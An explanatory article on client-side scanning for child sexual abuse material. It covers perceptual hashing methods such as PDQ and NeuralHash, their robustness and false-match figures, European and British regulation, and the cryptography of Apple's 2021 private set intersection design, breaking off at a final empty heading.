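# Client-side scanning: checking content before encryption, and whether the method could be used on a digital mind

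## What client-side scanning is and why it was proposed

Client-side scanning is the automated inspection of messages, pictures or other files on a user's own phone or computer, before the device encrypts them or after it decrypts them. The user's device is called the "client", and the company's machine that relays the messages is called the "server". Governments and child-protection groups have promoted the method mainly as a way to find images or videos of child sexual abuse, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It seems to offer a compromise in which people keep encrypted messaging and forbidden content can still be found.

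Client-side scanning grew out of two developments that converged in the late 2010s. Paul Rosenzweig's 2020 Lawfare essay, *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning*, described them as the growth of abuse material online and the spread of encryption that prevents service providers and the police from accessing any content, lawful or not. He found the idea attractive but thought it raised too many technical, legal and policy uncertainties for anyone to adopt it yet.

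### One message, from sender to recipient

Suppose Ana sends Ben a photograph through a messaging app. Nearly every app encrypts the picture on its way, turning it into data that is meaningless without the right key. Who can see the picture along the way depends on who holds that key.

In the older arrangement, the company holds the key. Ana's phone encrypts the photograph and sends it to the company's server, which decrypts it, encrypts it again and sends it to Ben. A stranger on the same wireless network can't see the photograph, but the company can look at it at any time. *SoK*, a survey of moderation on encrypted services (Rahalkar and Virgaonkar, 2022), describes this as the traditional set-up for messaging platforms. Encrypting the stored copy as well protects it against a burglar in the data centre, but not against the company if the company keeps the key.

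With end-to-end encryption, only the two phones hold the keys. Ana's phone encrypts the photograph, the server passes on data it cannot read, and Ben's phone decrypts it. The company does not learn what Ana sent, but it typically still learns that her account sent something to Ben's, when, and from which internet address. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, defines a service as end-to-end encrypted if only the sender and the authorised recipients know the keys. Most of the later argument depends on this definition. Signal and WhatsApp meet it, as does some cloud storage, where only the owner of the files holds the keys.

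The photograph is still readable in two places, on Ana's phone before encryption and on Ben's phone after decryption. Client-side scanning checks it there, at what we can call the encryption boundary.

### How services searched before, and what encryption took away

Long before anyone proposed scanning content on phones, companies scanned it on their own servers, where they could read it. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique of client-side scanning by fourteen computer security researchers, describes the process. The company chooses a method for turning pictures into short fingerprints and gives it to a curator, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The curator returns a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. The server then compares uploads with the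 list, human reviewers may check suspected matches, and confirmed cases go to the authorities as local law requires. The company works from fingerprints because merely possessing such images is an offence in many countries, while the curator has legal cover to keep the originals.

Scanning content on a server lets the company keep its algorithm secret, use all the computing power it needs, and look for patterns across many accounts at once, as spam filters do. But this is expensive. Abelson and colleagues put the number of human moderators at Facebook alone at 15,000, and they suggest that saving such costs may be one reason firms adopt end-to-end encryption.

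According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), NCMEC received over 21 million reports in 2020, more than a million of them relating to EU countries, and about 29.4 million in 2021. A few providers sent the vast majority. These figures do not show how many offenders the police caught or how many children they reached. Abelson and colleagues complained that there were no proper statistics on outcomes, and asked anyone who wants scanning extended to phones to first publish how many cases led to prosecutions and convictions.

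End-to-end encryption stops this kind of search at the comparison stage. The server holds only encrypted data, and a fingerprint of that data is useless for matching because the same photograph encrypted under two different keys produces two unrelated strings.

Even when messages are encrypted, recipients can report them and companies can study metadata, the information about who contacts whom and how often. Kamara and colleagues judged these two methods the most likely to preserve encryption's guarantees to users. Rahalkar and Virgaonkar describe message franking, a system Facebook built to verify user reports. The sender's app attaches a kind of sealed receipt to the message, and Facebook signs the receipt without being able to read what it covers. If the recipient later reports the message, he sends it to Facebook with the key that opens the receipt, and Facebook can check that he did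 not invent the message.

These methods work for harassment, where one party wants the other stopped. They do much less where both parties want the exchange, since two people who trade abuse images have little reason to report each other. The case for client-side scanning is strongest here. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports supporters' argument that nothing else can find CSAM sent over end-to-end encrypted services. That is probably a little too strong, since metadata, group names and profile pictures give some groups away, but it seems close to right for a picture sent privately between two willing people.

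### Five steps on the device

Client-side scanning keeps the old routine and moves most of it to the phone. The company first ships the fingerprint list, or a trained model, to users' devices along with an ordinary software update, and refreshes it the same way. After that, the process has five steps:

1. Compute. The device turns the item into a fingerprint (usually a perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture) or into a score from a classifier, a trained model that estimates whether content it has never seen belongs to a forbidden category.
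2. Compare. The software checks the fingerprint against the list, or the score against a cut-off. The list may sit on the device or on a server, as Access Now's *why client side scanning is lose lose proposition* points out.
3. Decide. A rule turns the result into an action. One match may be enough, or the system may wait for several.
4. Report. Word of the hit leaves the device, normally for the company that runs the service.
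5. Review. The company checks the hit, perhaps with a second automated scan and then with a human reviewer, and passes confirmed cases to a body such as NCMEC or to the police.

Client-side scanning follows nearly the same steps as scanning on a server, but moving them to the user's phone makes a large difference. A company's server holds what users have chosen to send or store there, while a phone also holds notes, drafts and pictures that their owner never meant to share with anyone, and the same software could search those. Part of the scanning system also has to sit on hardware that the company does not control, where people can take it apart.

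Client-side scanning inspects everyone's content while it is still readable and leaves the encryption unchanged. The older proposal, which critics call a backdoor, was to keep a spare key for the authorities, which would let whoever held it decrypt messages.

### What happens on a hit

Some scanners don't report what they find. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) announced two features that differed in this respect. The first was for children's accounts in the Messages app. A model on the phone would judge whether a picture was sexually explicit and, if so, blur it and warn the child before the child opened or sent it, and Apple would learn nothing. The second would compare photographs bound for iCloud, Apple's online storage, with a list of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Once an account had enough matches, Apple's staff would review them, disable the account and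 send a report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

A warning leaves the choice with the user, so a mistaken one is little more than a brief annoyance, whereas a mistaken block stops a lawful message. Blocking also shows the sender exactly what the scanner flags, which helps anyone who wants to get round it. However, a block doesn't require a report or human review. The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* explains that services that match fingerprints can already remove content automatically without a reviewer seeing it.

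Reporting differs because it sends information about private content off the phone. The user may never know, since Apple, for example, designed its photo matching so that users could not learn whether a picture had matched. A mistake can lead to someone losing an account and, if the reviewers miss it, to police involvement.

For some accounts, Apple's children's feature could message the parents if the child went ahead and viewed a flagged picture. This is also a form of reporting, and it may be harmful. Abelson and colleagues note that most threats to children come from people they know, including family members, and that some children need privacy at home.

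The same researchers hold that their security analysis applies no matter whom the system notifies. This seems partly right, because software that warns a user already contains much of what is needed to report her, and an update could add the rest. But the outcomes still differ, since a scanner that only warns the user reveals nothing about the message to anyone else. The objection to such a scanner is about what it might become.

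### Known images, new images and conversations

The difficulty of scanning depends on what the scanner is looking for. The European Commission divides online child sexual abuse into known material, new material and grooming. Known material is images and videos that someone has already found and confirmed as CSAM. New material is likely to be CSAM, but nobody has confirmed it yet. In grooming, an adult approaches a child online, mostly through words, with the aim of sexual abuse.

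To detect known material, the software only has to recognise a copy of something a person judged when it was added to the list. New material is on no list, so a classifier has to judge it. Grooming is even harder to detect, because a sentence that is innocent from a cousin can be sinister from a stranger, and the evidence may be spread over weeks of conversation. Abelson and colleagues give a related example of how badly crude text scanning could go wrong. Europol, the EU's police agency, has used a list of some 5,000 words to search for talk of drugs and guns. On everybody's phone, a list like that would presumably flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists.

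Searching only for known material would therefore be simpler. The Commission argues for going further because known images mostly record past abuse. Finding them helps victims considerably by keeping the pictures from circulating further, but detecting new images and grooming might lead to a child who is being abused now. Automated detection involves the most guesswork in these cases, which are also the most urgent.

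### Does encryption survive it?

Supporters and critics often seem to have different promises of end-to-end encryption in mind. Under a literal reading of the definition that Kamara and colleagues use, a service with client-side scanning is still end-to-end encrypted, because only Ana and Ben hold the keys. But Kamara and colleagues also infer from the definition that those in between cannot learn anything about the content, which is no longer true if the scanner reports its results. Even from a clean result, the company learns that the picture was not on the list.

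Child-protection groups emphasize that client-side scanning does not require handing over encryption keys and that a well-built scanner would disclose little. WeProtect, an alliance against online abuse, welcomed Apple's Messages feature in *Apple’s fresh approach to child protection can be a game-changer* because Apple would get no access to the messages. The point is fair for that feature, at least as far as Apple is concerned, but it does not apply to the photo matching, which was meant to give Apple information. Critics focus on the consequences of scanning. In an open letter that TechRadar's *Chat Control* reported in December 2026, more than 600 researchers compared scanning before encryption to a camera in every living room that forwards footage of domestic disputes to the police. The comparison leaves out how narrow a match against a list of known images can be, but it fits better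 as the search widens to new images and conversations.

There have been three main attempts to use the method. Apple announced its photo matching in August 2021 and shelved it in 2022 after heavy criticism. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed that authorities could order services to search their users' content, including encrypted content. By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally removed encrypted content from the text, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a company to use accredited software to find CSAM, even in private messages, but Martin found that by mid-November 2026 Ofcom had not announced that it had accredited any tool.

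### The same scheme for a mind

All three attempts concern people's files and messages, but the same arrangement could be considered for a digital mind, meaning one that runs as software, such as an emulated brain or an AI system with interests of its own. Whoever operates the computer could in principle read such a mind's memories and thoughts, much as the company in the older arrangement could look at Ana's photograph. Encryption might prevent this, if the computer could run the mind without the operator being able to read it. Other people might then want some assurance about what the mind does to them, or what somebody is doing to it. The question is whether someone could check only what enters and leaves the mind while its thoughts stay encrypted.

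The comparison between a phone and a digital mind is imperfect. A scanner on Ana's phone can read her whole photograph before the phone encrypts it, but a thought that never leaves a digital mind doesn't pass through a point where a scanner could read it in full.

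## How an image or a message is turned into something a machine can match

A scanner that searches for known material has to recognise a copy of a picture from its fingerprint alone. This fingerprint, called a hash, is a short string of digits that a fixed procedure computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash. The important property for scanning is how much the hash changes when the file changes slightly.

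### Why an ordinary hash fails

Most hashes in everyday computing are cryptographic, designed so that even the smallest change in the input scrambles the output. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit in memory. Chen, Gan and Yu (2024), in their survey *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia*, call this the avalanche effect. It is useful for checking passwords and for detecting whether someone has tampered with a file.

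If somebody changes one pixel of Ana's photograph to the next shade of blue, no one will notice, but its SHA-256 hash will be completely different, so a search for the old hash will miss the altered copy. Police still use cryptographic hashes to find exact copies, which they do quickly and with practically no false matches. But copies of pictures rarely stay exact for long. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), Australian police and university researchers, explain in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* that offenders add text or convert files to another format, and that the services carrying the pictures often alter them too. Whenever the software fails to recognise a copy, an investigator may have to look at the same abuse again. The researchers conservatively estimate that there are hundreds of thousands of these repeat exposures a year in Australian law enforcement alone.

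### Shrink, transform, compare

Unlike a cryptographic hash, a perceptual hash should still match after an image is resized or recompressed. It should also differ clearly between different pictures, take up little space and not allow anyone to reconstruct the image. Chen and colleagues point out that the first two aims conflict, because a hash that tolerates more changes tends to be worse at telling similar pictures apart.

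*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) sorts perceptual hashes into three groups: those that divide the image into squares, those that turn it into waves, and those that use machine learning. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009, belongs to the first group. It removes the colour, divides the picture into squares and computes a set of numbers from them, according to the Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM*. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that the resulting hash is 1,152 bits long and that over 70 companies use the system. Microsoft restricts access to the software, so outsiders have tested it less than one would expect given its importance. One outside test, Steinebach (2024), found that it withstood lossy compression but had limited robustness to cropping.

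It is easier to see inside PDQ, which turns pictures into waves. Facebook made the code public in August 2019, and Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, said it owed much to an older method named pHash. The documentation of one version on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, gives the steps:

1. Shrink. The software reduces the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
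2. Remove the colour. Only the brightness of each pixel remains.
3. Blur. A filter averages neighbouring pixels and leaves a grid of 64 by 64.
4. Transform. A piece of mathematics called the discrete cosine transform rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark down to fine ripples. PDQ keeps a block of 16 by 16 numbers, each of which gives the strength of one of the broader patterns.
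5. Compare with the median. The software finds the middle value of those 256 numbers and writes a 1 for each number above it and a 0 for each of the others.

The result is a 256-bit hash. The method works because it discards nearly everything in the picture except the broad patterns. JPEG compression saves space partly by dropping fine detail that people hardly notice, so it changes the hash very little.

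Suppose the transform had produced just eight numbers for Ana's photograph: 41, −7, 12, 3, −20, 5, −1 and 9. The median is 4, halfway between the two middle values, so the hash is 10100101. Ben's app recompresses the picture, and the numbers become 40, −7, 11, 5, −19, 4, −1 and 9. The median is now 4.5 and the hash is 10110001. Only the fourth and sixth bits changed, because the other numbers were too far from the median to cross it.

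The software compares two hashes by counting the positions at which they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. Here it is 2. For two unrelated pictures, each bit has a roughly even chance of matching, so two PDQ hashes should differ in about 128 of their 256 bits. Dalins and colleagues recommend a distance of 30 or less for a confident match, while the software documentation gives 31. The two limits are almost equivalent in practice because comparison with the median gives an ordinary picture's hash as many ones as zeros, so two such hashes can only differ in an even number of places.

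Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten Australian child-exploitation investigations. When they converted each picture to another format, 99.96% of the copies stayed within the cut-off, and nearly 95% kept exactly the same hash. Adding small text also had little effect on matching. When the team put an opaque police logo in the corner, a quarter as wide as the picture's shorter side, PDQ missed just over half of the copies, though the researchers regarded this as an extreme test. Cropping was much worse, as removing less than 5% of the image pushed the distance past 30, and by about 20% the results were close to those for unrelated pictures. This fits how the hash works, because a crop shifts and stretches everything relative to the frame, which changes all the wave patterns together.

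Video is even harder to match. Facebook's companion method, TMK+PDQF, samples 15 frames a second, describes each with a version of PDQ and averages the results over time. In the Australian tests, it worked well on videos with lower quality or a new file format, but adding a five-second title screen at the start sharply reduced its performance.

### A network and ninety-six cuts

Apple's NeuralHash, designed for its 2021 plan, belongs to the third group. Instead of the wave patterns, it uses a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted NeuralHash from a Mac for *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* and describe two stages. The network takes in a colour picture of 360 by 360 pixels and produces a vector, here a list of 128 numbers. The software then turns the vector into 96 bits by checking which side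 of each of 96 dividing surfaces it falls on.

The network is trained on pairs of images. Some pairs contain an image and an altered copy of it, perhaps cropped or rescaled, while others contain two different images. Training adjusts the network until an image and its altered copy give vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and different images give vectors that point further apart. Struppek and colleagues note that Apple did not say which images it had trained on. This matters because a network may do worse on images unlike those in its training. The Eclectic Light Company warned that extending NeuralHash to other kinds of image would therefore take more than adding new hashes to the list.

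The dividing surfaces are called hyperplanes. A hyperplane divides a space of 4 or 128 dimensions in two, just as a straight line through the centre divides a sheet of paper. Each hyperplane is described by a list of numbers as long as the vector. To find which side of the hyperplane the vector is on, the software multiplies each number in the vector by the matching number in the list and adds up the results. A positive sum gives a 1 and a negative sum gives a 0.

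Take a network that gives only four numbers, and three hyperplanes chosen at random: A is (1, 0, −1, 2), B is (−1, 1, 1, 0) and C is (0, −2, 1, 1). If Ana's photograph has the vector (0.8, −0.3, 0.5, 0.1), the sum for A is 0.8 + 0 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the first bit is 1. The other results follow in the same way:

| Picture | Vector | A | B | C | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.8, −0.3, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 101 |
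| Recompressed copy | (0.7, −0.2, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 101 |
| Heavily cropped copy | (0.5, −0.4, 0.8, 0.1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.7 | 001 |
| Unrelated picture | (−0.5, −0.6, 0.2, 0.1) | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 011 |

Recompression moved all three sums, but none of them crossed zero, so the copy has the same hash as the original. The heavier crop pushed one sum just past zero, which changed one bit. The unrelated picture differs from the original in two of the three bits.

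If the angle between two vectors is θ degrees, a random hyperplane through the centre separates them with probability θ/180. At 10 degrees, about 5 of 96 bits would differ on average. Vectors with nothing in common are typically at right angles, so half of their bits would differ on average.

### How the two compare

McKeown and Buchanan (2022) tested six methods, including PDQ and NeuralHash, for *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*. They used a collection of one million ordinary photographs from the website Flickr, altered 250,000 of them in several ways and compared each copy with its original. They left out PhotoDNA because they could not readily get hold of it. Some of their averages were:

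| Change to the picture | PDQ bits changed | NeuralHash bits changed | NeuralHash copies with an identical hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong JPEG compression | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49% |
| Enlarged by half | 2.4% | 0.4% | 74% |
| Small watermark | 10.3% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| 5% cut from every edge | 32.6% | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| Black border added | 39.5% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Mirrored | 49.8% | 28.2% | 0.1% |

With both methods, unrelated photographs differed in about 50% of their bits, so PDQ treats a mirrored copy as practically a new picture. A scanner can also hash flipped and rotated versions to catch such copies, but this slows the search and makes innocent pictures more likely to match something.

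NeuralHash did clearly better on crops and borders, as expected of a network trained on altered copies. But Apple's matching scheme relied on identical hashes, and Apple stated that a slightly cropped or resized copy would keep the hash of its original. The last column shows that only about one cropped copy in a hundred did. The crop removed 19% of the picture's area, which may be more than Apple meant by "slightly". The software tested may also differ from what Apple planned to release. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported that when a developer found NeuralHash code in an earlier version of the iPhone's system, Apple replied that it was not the version meant for detecting CSAM. McKeown and Buchanan extracted theirs from a later release, but it isn't clear that this was the finished version either. I think the figures are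 good evidence about this type of hash, and weaker evidence about what Apple would have shipped.

### Where to put the cut-off

A scanner that accepts near matches needs a cut-off, the largest distance between two hashes that still counts as a match. A looser cut-off catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures whose hashes happen to be close.

*Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) gives an idea of how many false alarms looser cut-offs cause. Its researchers chose cut-offs of 32.5% of the bits for PDQ and 10% for NeuralHash, and each wrongly flagged 1% of innocent images. At 32.5%, PDQ would have caught nearly half of McKeown and Buchanan's cropped copies. At the recommended 30 bits, or about 12%, it would have caught almost none. NeuralHash, at its 10% cut-off, would have caught most of them. The two teams used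 different pictures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that PDQ can cope with modest cropping only at a false-alarm rate that would be unworkable on a large messaging service.

False matches at these distances are more common among real pictures than they would be if every bit were a coin toss, in which case they would be extremely rare. In some 50 million comparisons between randomly chosen photographs, McKeown and Buchanan found at least one pair whose PDQ hashes differed in only 10 bits. The two photographs may have shown the same scene, though the paper doesn't say. Shared features also make hashes more similar. Adding the same black border to unrelated photographs reduced their average distance under pHash from 49% to 43%, but had almost no effect under NeuralHash. A longer list also makes false matches more likely, since every innocent picture is compared with each entry on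 it.

No cut-off removes the problem, so services usually have people check the matches. If a service sets its matching to miss as little as possible, Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* advises it to send a larger share of the matches to human reviewers, unless it verifies the content with some other technology. The guidance covers intimate pictures that people share without consent. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) recommends that certain services use hash matching for this kind of material too.

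### What is on no list

Even with a well-chosen cut-off, hash matching can't find new material, or an image that police in another country have confirmed but not shared. It may also miss a second photograph from the same session as a listed one, if the child or the camera has moved enough. A newly generated image has no listed original to match. Text can have fingerprints too, and Chen and colleagues describe their use in finding plagiarism, but they only help when somebody reuses the same words, so they can't identify the new messages that a man writes when he is grooming a child.

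To search for any of this, a scanner needs a classifier. Its early stages can be much like those of NeuralHash, in which a network turns the picture into a list of numbers. NeuralHash then converts the list into bits, while a classifier combines the numbers into a single score, say between 0 and 1.

A classifier requires several things that hash matching does not. Its developers need a large collection of labelled examples, both of the forbidden category and of innocent pictures that resemble it. For CSAM this is a serious obstacle, because few organisations may lawfully hold the examples. Someone also has to define the category, including its borderline cases. After a hash match, a reviewer can check whether the picture is the same as one that somebody has already confirmed, but a classifier hit has no original, so the reviewer has to judge the picture afresh and sometimes guess a person's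 age.

Simpler classifiers already run on phones. Apple's warning feature for children, announced in 2021, reached users that December and now checks pictures and videos for nudity in Messages, AirDrop and several other places. Apple says the feature does not notify parents, a change from the original plan. But nudity is much easier to detect than abuse. A classifier for new CSAM has to distinguish abuse images from pictures of a toddler in the bath or an adult who looks young, and these pictures may share most of their visible features.

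To detect grooming, a classifier breaks the text of a message into pieces, turns the pieces into numbers and scores the result. Matching a photograph against a list needs only the photograph, but detecting grooming depends so much on context that the software would probably need to keep or reread the conversation and have some information about who is taking part. It would also have to handle slang, jokes and every language that users write in.

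Independent evidence of reliability is harder to get for these classifiers than for hashes. McKeown and Buchanan could test PDQ on holiday photos because a hash treats all pictures alike. A fair test of a CSAM classifier needs real CSAM, and one of a grooming classifier needs real conversations between offenders and children, along with many innocent conversations. Outside researchers can seldom get either without help from the police or a company that sells or uses the tool. Instead of a single accuracy figure, a useful test would report how much of the forbidden material the classifier finds and how much innocent material it flags at the same setting, measured on content like that of the service in question.

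Regulators have so far said more about how to judge these tools than about how well they work. In draft guidance on detection technology, quoted in SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures*, Ofcom accepts that any such tool trades false positives against false negatives, and asks services to balance the removal of lawful content against the failure to detect harm. In December 2024 it opened a consultation, *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024), on the minimum accuracy a tool must reach before a company can be made to use it. No accreditation had been announced by mid-November 2026, so there was still no official British judgment on whether any classifier for new images or grooming is accurate enough.

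## Apple's 2021 plan: matching in secret and reporting above a threshold

Apple designed its photo matching so that users could not read the list of known CSAM and Apple would not see photos that weren't on it. It used private set intersection (PSI), a family of cryptographic protocols that find the items two lists share without revealing the rest of either list. The two lists were the hashes of known CSAM and the hashes of a user's photos.

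The list had to stay secret because anyone who could test pictures against it could find out which ones were safe to keep, or alter a picture until it no longer matched. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) sets out several further requirements. Every phone in the world had to use the same table. Phones had to process each photo as it arrived, and they could send messages to Apple's server but not receive the result. Most PSI protocols reveal every match, but Apple wanted to open nothing until an account had a certain number of matches.

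### A table of disguised hashes

Suppose Ana has turned on iCloud Photos and takes a photo. Before uploading it, her phone computes the photo's NeuralHash, y, and looks it up in a list that Apple has disguised.

Apple disguises the list with an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together or multiplied by whole numbers. The multiplication is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the multiplier from the result. A public function H turns each hash x on the list into a point H(x). Apple multiplies this point by a secret number α and stores the result, αH(x), in the table. It also publishes the point L = αG, where G is a standard public point.

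The phone can't recognise a match among these disguised entries, so it needs another way to know where to look. Apple arranges the entries by cuckoo hashing, in which two public functions give each hash two possible cells in the table. If a new entry's cell is occupied, the old entry moves to its other cell, displacing any entry already there, and so on. Apple drops the few entries that don't fit. A different random selection is dropped at each update, so this matters little when the aim is to find people with many listed images. Apple fills the empty cells with random points, because users who could see which cells were empty would learn that certain hashes would not match.

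However long the list is, Ana's phone only has to look in two cells.

### A key that works only for a match

For each of these cells, the phone now has three points: the published L, its own H(y), and P, the content of the cell. If the photo is on the list and this is its cell, then P = αH(y). Since L = αG, multiplying by the same secret number α turns G into L and H(y) into P. Cryptographers call three such points a Diffie-Hellman tuple. They believe that no practical method can tell such a tuple from three random points without α, so nothing on the phone shows whether the photo matched.

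The phone instead prepares a test that only Apple can finish. It picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes two new points:

Q = βH(y) + γG

S = βP + γL

Moni Naor and Omer Reingold devised this step in 1997. If the cell matches, then S = βαH(y) + γαG, which equals αQ. The phone uses S to make an encryption key and sends Apple Q but not S. Apple multiplies Q by α. If the photo is on the list, the result is S, and Apple can use it to make the same key.

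This example uses small numbers in place of points to make the arithmetic easier to follow. All numbers wrap around at 101, so 103 counts as 2. G = 5 and α = 7, so L = 35. Ana's photo has H(y) = 20, and her phone picks β = 3 and γ = 4.

| | The cell holds Ana's photo | The cell holds something else |
|---|---|---|
| P | 7 × 20 = 140, or 39 | 50 |
| Q = 3 × 20 + 4 × 5 | 80 | 80 |
| S = 3P + 4 × 35 | 257, or 55 | 290, or 88 |
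| Apple's result, 7 × 80 | 560, or 55 | 560, or 55 |

On the left, Apple's result equals S. On the right, Apple gets 55 while the phone used 88, and Apple can't correct the error. For each of the 101 possible values of S, exactly one choice of β and γ gives that value together with Q = 80. Since the phone chose both at random and never sent them, Q contains no clue about which S it used. (With ordinary numbers anyone could find α by dividing 35 by 5, which is why the real protocol needs a curve.)

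### What the voucher holds

Ana's phone puts the results into what Apple calls a safety voucher and uploads it with the photo. The voucher contains the photo's NeuralHash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy, under two layers of encryption.

For the inner layer, the phone uses a single key for the whole account. Ana's devices all hold this key and never send it to Apple directly. For the outer layer, the phone uses a new key for each photo. It encrypts two copies of this photo key, one with the S from each of the two cells, and adds them to the voucher in random order, along with the two values of Q. The outer layer also covers one share of the account key, a fragment that is useless on its own.

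When the voucher arrives, Apple tries to decrypt both copies. If the photo isn't on the list, both attempts fail, and the encryption scheme lets Apple detect the failure. If the photo is on the list, one attempt works and Apple obtains the photo key. It can then remove the outer layer of encryption and now has one share of the account key, but the picture is still encrypted under that key.

### Three shares make a key

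Apple splits the account key by a method called Shamir secret sharing. Suppose that three matches are enough to open an account's vouchers and that the account key is the number 11. The phone hides the key in a curve, f(x) = 11 + 3x + 2x², having picked the 3 and the 2 at random. The key is the height of the curve at x = 0. Each share is another point on the curve, and three matching photos might give Apple these:

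- x = 1, f(x) = 16
- x = 2, f(x) = 25
- x = 4, f(x) = 55

Apple knows that the curve has the form c + bx + ax², so it has three equations. Subtracting the first from the second gives b + 3a = 9. Subtracting the second from the third gives 2b + 12a = 30, which simplifies to b + 6a = 15. So a = 2, b = 3, and the key, c, is 11.

From the first two shares alone, Apple could work out only that c = 7 + 2a. The key, c, would be 7 if a were 0, or 9 if a were 1. With ordinary whole numbers, Apple would still learn that the key is odd. The real scheme avoids this by using numbers that wrap around, as in the earlier example, so two shares leave every possible key equally likely, however much computing power Apple has. *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System* (Pinkas, 2021) therefore calls this part of the design unconditionally secure.

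A higher threshold requires a curve with more terms. Apple expected to begin with a threshold of 30 images, based on a cautious assumption about how often NeuralHash would match innocent pictures. Its documents are slightly inconsistent about whether an account has to reach the threshold or exceed it.

Each photo's identifier determines where its share lies on the curve. If Ana's tablet uploads the same photo again, it produces the same share and the photo counts once. But if she copies one picture from a memory stick to each of two devices, it gets two identifiers and counts twice. Bhowmick and colleagues wrote that Apple would handle this outside the protocol, but they did not describe how.

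### Decoys that hide the count

In the scheme described so far, Apple could count an account's matches, because it can remove the outer layer only from vouchers for matching pictures. To prevent this, the phone replaces some genuine vouchers with synthetic ones. For each synthetic voucher, the phone computes Q = βG and S = βL, so S always equals αQ and Apple can always remove the outer layer. The voucher contains random numbers instead of a share, and an encrypted string of zeros instead of the picture.

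Once an account has enough real matches, Apple must then discard the decoys, or their false shares would spoil the calculation. So each voucher also carries a tag. If three matches are enough, the tag on a genuine voucher is a point on a secret straight line, while the tag on a decoy is a random point. Any two points lie on some line, so two genuine tags look no different from decoys, but three on the same line stand out. For higher thresholds, the phone uses more complicated curves. It uses many of them at once so that Apple can separate the genuine tags with fairly simple algebra instead of trying every combination.

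A 2021 explanation of the protocol on the blog Decentralized Thoughts gives the example of a threshold of 30 and an account with 95 vouchers that pass the first test. If 25 are real matches and 70 are decoys, Apple can't open any of the pictures or tell which vouchers are real matches.

It can still make an estimate, however. Suppose phones picked decoys independently at a rate that gave an account like this one 70 on average. The number of decoys would rarely differ from 70 by more than about 17, so a total of 95 matches would strongly suggest that some were real. Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* described this weakness and noted that Apple could reduce it by having each phone vary its rate at random. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* criticized Apple for never quantifying the uncertainty. It also found that updates to the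 table could expose decoys. If the same photo is uploaded before and after an update, a decoy passes both times, but a real match may fail once because Apple dropped its entry from one of the tables.

Apple (2021) overstated the protocol's privacy in its *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* when it claimed that below the threshold its servers would "learn nothing about any of the user's photos". Apple gets a list of the photos that are either matches or decoys, so it also learns that the others are not matches. This is harmless for most users.

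### What the proofs cover

Bhowmick and colleagues proved two privacy claims by imagining an ideal version of the system, in which a trusted go-between takes both lists and tells Apple only what the design allows. They then showed that someone with only this permitted information could make fake vouchers that no practical test could distinguish from real ones. The real vouchers therefore give Apple no further information it could use.

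The security claim for the list is that a dishonest user can learn only its length. The claim for users is that a dishonest Apple can learn only the permitted output for the list it actually put in the table. The cryptographer Mihir Bellare supplied a separate proof that also gave evidence of security for the key sizes Apple meant to use. He cautioned that a security proof applies to an abstract model and doesn't cover everything that can go wrong in a real system.

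The privacy of Ana's unlisted photos doesn't depend on the elliptic curve. Educated Guesswork suggested that a quantum computer, which could break such curves, would let Apple open every voucher. Decentralized Thoughts disagreed, and its argument seems right. A quantum computer would help someone find α, but Apple already knows α, and for an unlisted photo α gives no information about S. A quantum computer would expose the list, but the unlisted photos would stay safe as long as the ordinary encryption held.

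The proofs also don't establish what is on the list. The protocol compares only hashes, so it can't distinguish an abuse image from a political cartoon. Educated Guesswork notes that Apple could have used the same system to find people with copies of a particular digital artwork. Apple could also have hidden extra entries in the cells meant for random filler. According to Decentralized Thoughts, a further cryptographic proof could show that the filler was random without revealing the list. Apple relied on other safeguards, including a rule that every entry must come from child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions.

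Pinkas stated that a hash that isn't on the list has a negligible chance of matching, comparable to an attacker's chance of guessing an encryption key. This is true of the matching step, but two different pictures can have the same NeuralHash, and the protocol would then treat them as the same picture.

### A phone that does not cooperate

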